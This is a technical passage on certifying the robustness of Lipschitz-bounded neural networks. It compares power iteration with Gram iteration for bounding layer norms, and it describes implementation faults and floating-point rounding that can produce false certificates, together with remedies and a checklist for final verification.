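In exact arithmetic, the estimate is never too high, because it is the length of Wv for some vector v of length 1, and W stretches no such vector by more than its norm. Any error therefore makes the certified radius too large, and the errors multiply across layers. If the estimate is 1% too low in each of 20 layers, every certified radius is 22% too large. In the example, starting from (1, 1) would be even worse, because that vector has no component along the top singular direction. The estimate would stay at 1 and double the radius.

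Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, measured how slowly power iteration can converge. On random 2,000 × 1,000 matrices, it needed at least 90 rounds to match the true norm to machine precision, and up to 5,000 in some runs. They also found an underestimate in a pretrained ResNet18. For one layer, a formula of Singla and Feizi that is an upper bound in theory gave 2.03, while a longer power iteration on the layer itself gave 2.05. Power iteration approaches the norm from below, so the true norm is at least 2.05. The 2.03 was too low because the program evaluated the formula with power iteration as well.

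### Gram iteration

Delattre and colleagues propose a method that approaches the norm from above. The Gram matrix GᵀG has the squares of G's singular values as its own singular values. Forming Gram matrices repeatedly therefore makes the largest singular value dominate the others very quickly. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so it gives an upper bound at every stage. The steps are:

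1. Set G = W and r = 0.
2. Let f be the Frobenius norm of G. Replace r by 2(r + log f), and G by the Gram matrix of G/f.
3. Repeat step 2 until it has run t times.
4. Return (‖G‖_F · eʳ) raised to the power 1/2ᵗ.

The number r keeps track of the rescaling, which prevents overflow. Without it, a singular value of 3 would grow to about 10⁴⁸⁸ after ten rounds, beyond the range of 64-bit numbers. For the matrix in the example, whose norm is 2, the two methods give:

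| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.844 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.988 | 2.001 |
| 3 | 1.9993 | 2.000002 |

The largest possible overestimate is also known in advance. It occurs when all n singular values of the matrix are equal, which makes the result after t rounds too large by a factor of n raised to the power 1/2ᵗ⁺¹. For n = 1,000, the overestimate is 11% after five rounds and 0.34% after ten. Power iteration has no comparable guarantee, since its accuracy depends on the starting vector and on the gap between the top two singular values.

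However, each round takes more computation than a round of power iteration, because it multiplies whole matrices rather than a matrix by a vector. For a convolution, Delattre and colleagues apply the method to the small matrix at each frequency and take the largest result. This bounds the norm for images that wrap around at the edges, so a zero-padded layer needs the padding correction described earlier.

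### Faults in a reference implementation

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes three faults in the public implementation of GloRo, the method that adds an extra class for uncertified inputs. Each fault could produce false certificates.

One fault was in the power iteration. After each multiplication, the code divided the vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹, to avoid dividing by zero. When a layer's weights are small, the vector's length can be far below 10⁻⁹, so the divided vector is much shorter than 1 and the estimated norm is too low. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the error was nearly 6%.

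To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST classifier to 98.45% accuracy. They then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last layer, which leaves the scores unchanged. The GloRo code reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1.58. But they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, so the true figure can't have been above about 13%.

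The code also mishandled ties. To find the runner-up, it excluded every class whose score equalled the highest, when it should have excluded only the winning class. If all the scores were equal, no runner-up remained, and the code certified the input at every radius. Such an input lies on a decision boundary, where the correct radius is zero. Leino and colleagues point out in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) that their method always rejects such inputs, so the mistake was only in the code. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input whose scores are all zero, and Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for three image classifiers.

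The remaining fault came from rounding. In a toy network with weights near 10⁻³⁸, the squares of the weights rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so the code computed Lipschitz constants of 0 and certified every input.

Tobler and colleagues then wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that proves that code meets its specification. The certifier uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. It computes norms by Gram iteration. The matrix entries would grow longer with each round, so the certifier shortens them to 16 decimal places after each one. If E is the part cut off, the norm before shortening is at most the norm afterwards plus ‖E‖. The certifier therefore adds a bound on ‖E‖, which keeps the result an upper bound.

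On normally trained networks, the verified certifier and the GloRo code nearly agreed. At a radius of 0.3 on MNIST, the verified certifier certified 95.74% of the test images and the GloRo code certified 95.76%. On CIFAR-10 the difference was 0.30 percentage points. The faults therefore cast little doubt on published GloRo results, but they matter a great deal when someone else supplies the weights. Computing the norms with exact fractions is slow, taking 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. The verified certifier also handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases.

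### Code that builds a different layer

When a layer orthogonalises its own weights, stopping early can break the bound with some methods but not others. Björck's iteration keeps the bound even if it stops after one round, provided the program first divides the matrix by an estimate of its norm that is at least half the true value. The division leaves no singular value above 2, and one round brings each of them to an absolute value of at most 1.

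A truncated exponential can break the bound, even if the program limits rotations to 1 radian, as Orthogonium does. Stopping the series after the sixth power then stretches some vectors by a factor of 1.00015. The product of the bounds for fifty such layers is 1.008, a small error that still invalidates a claimed bound of exactly 1.

Changing a layer's stride can also break a bound. If the 3 × 3 kernel with every weight equal to 1/3 moves three pixels at a time, its patches don't overlap and the layer has norm 1. If a programmer changes the stride to 1 without changing the normalisation, the norm rises to about 3.

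The proof for SOC, the layer that applies the exponential of a skew-symmetric convolution, assumes wrap-around padding, but its code pads with zeros. Boissin and colleagues note this mismatch and say its effect on the Lipschitz constant is hard to determine. The mismatch is harmless here because SOC stays orthogonal with zero padding.

To catch such errors, the tests in their library Orthogonium build the full matrix of a layer for an 8 × 8 image and compute all its singular values. The edges make up a large part of the result on such a small image, so padding errors are easy to see. The tests cover many combinations of kernel size, stride, dilation (gaps between the kernel's weights) and channel numbers, and check that the library rejects combinations for which no orthogonal layer exists. The tolerance ranges from 0.0001 to 0.005, depending on the method. If the largest singular value in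 each of 50 layers were 1.005, their product would be about 1.28, so passing the tests doesn't establish a bound of 1 for a whole network.

For activations, the tests compute the Jacobian at small random inputs and check its singular values. For residual blocks and other layers with trained weights, they measure the Jacobian's spectral norm before and after ten training steps to check that the updates don't break the bound. Boissin and colleagues report that their tests found an error in the existing HouseHolder activation, which reflects some pairs of values and leaves others unchanged. They say the original code lacked a factor of 1/√2, which gave the activation a Lipschitz constant of √2.

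This correction looks doubtful. In the source code on DEEL's *activations* documentation page, the function either reflects the input or leaves it unchanged, and both preserve its length. The two cases agree where they meet, so the function is already 1-Lipschitz before the division by √2, which shrinks every signal to 71% of its length. That can't produce a false certificate, but ten such activations would reduce the margins, and so the certified radii, by a factor of 32. Checking the smallest singular value as well as the largest would reveal this kind of error.

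### Rounding when the network runs

Rounding in 32-bit weights is usually negligible. The PyTorch documentation gives an example of an orthogonal layer with a residual WᵀW − I of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which allows the norm of W to be at most 1.00000025.

The 16-bit format bfloat16, which Hu and colleagues use to train LipNeXt, keeps two to three significant digits. It rounds cos 30°, which is 0.8660, to 0.8672. A matrix that should rotate the plane by 30° then stretches every vector by 0.1%, and a hundred such layers in sequence stretch it by about 11%. Computing the norms from the rounded weights accounts for this error, but not for the rounding of the values that pass through the network.

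No Lipschitz constant can cover that second kind of rounding. Near one million, 32-bit numbers are 1/16 apart. If a program adds 1,000,000 to the inputs 0.0312 and 0.0313, the results differ by 0.0625, which is 625 times the difference between the inputs. Inputs closer to the rounding threshold would give an even larger ratio.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether floating-point execution can make the verified certifier issue false certificates, since the certifier assumes that the network computes exactly. On three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates, but only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. At the usual radii, a search found none among the test images.

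Murray then altered the MNIST network by adding 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect again in the output layer. This would change almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it leaves rounding errors behind. Accuracy stayed at 98.33%, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that radius that the network classified differently, so their certificates were false. A similar change to the CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates.

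The remedy is to require a larger margin. Suppose rounding can change the gap between two scores by at most E₁ at the given input, and by at most E₂ at any input within ε of it. If L bounds how fast the exact gap can change, the prediction is safe when

computed gap > Lε + E₁ + E₂.

Murray bounds E₁ and E₂ layer by layer. The error after each layer is at most the incoming error times roughly the norm of the weight matrix, plus the new rounding error, which grows with the size of the activations. The program also checks that no number can overflow. The bounds can be much tighter if the program also runs the network once in 64-bit arithmetic and measures the actual errors and activations. The table gives the share of test inputs certified, whether or not the network classified them correctly:

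| Dataset | Radius | Rounding ignored | Worst-case allowance | Allowance with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST, 62 characters | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because its inputs are long relative to the radius. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input, while Lε grows with the radius. A typical CIFAR-10 input is about 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. The network's size doesn't explain the loss, since the EMNIST network has the same hidden layers.

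With 16-bit numbers, Murray's method certified nothing. Its error bounds become useless once the number of inputs to a layer reaches the inverse of the relative rounding error. For bfloat16, that happens at 256 inputs, far fewer than a wide LipNeXt layer has. The bounds may be too pessimistic for real hardware, because many processors add 16-bit products in 32-bit arithmetic, a case Murray leaves to future work.

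### Checks on the finished network

Training can use quick estimates, because the certificate depends only on the final weights. A trustworthy bound then requires a separate calculation:

1. Freeze the weights in the number format in which the network will run. Converting them to 16 bits afterwards would change the norms.
2. Bound every layer's norm from above, using its actual padding and stride, even if the layer is supposed to be orthogonal. Murray runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a proven bound on its rounding error. For the CIFAR-10 network, this took 19.5 seconds instead of 19 hours and gave almost identical norms.
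3. Multiply these bounds together with those for the activations, pooling and residual connections.
4. Certify an input only if its margin strictly exceeds the required value, including the allowance for rounding. This also rejects ties.
5. Attack the certified inputs. A failed attack proves nothing, but a single success within the certified radius shows that some part of the calculation is wrong. For their normally trained MNIST network, Tobler and colleagues certified 95.74% of the images, and 97.46% withstood their attacks, so the two results were consistent. The same kind of test exposed the false 98.42%.
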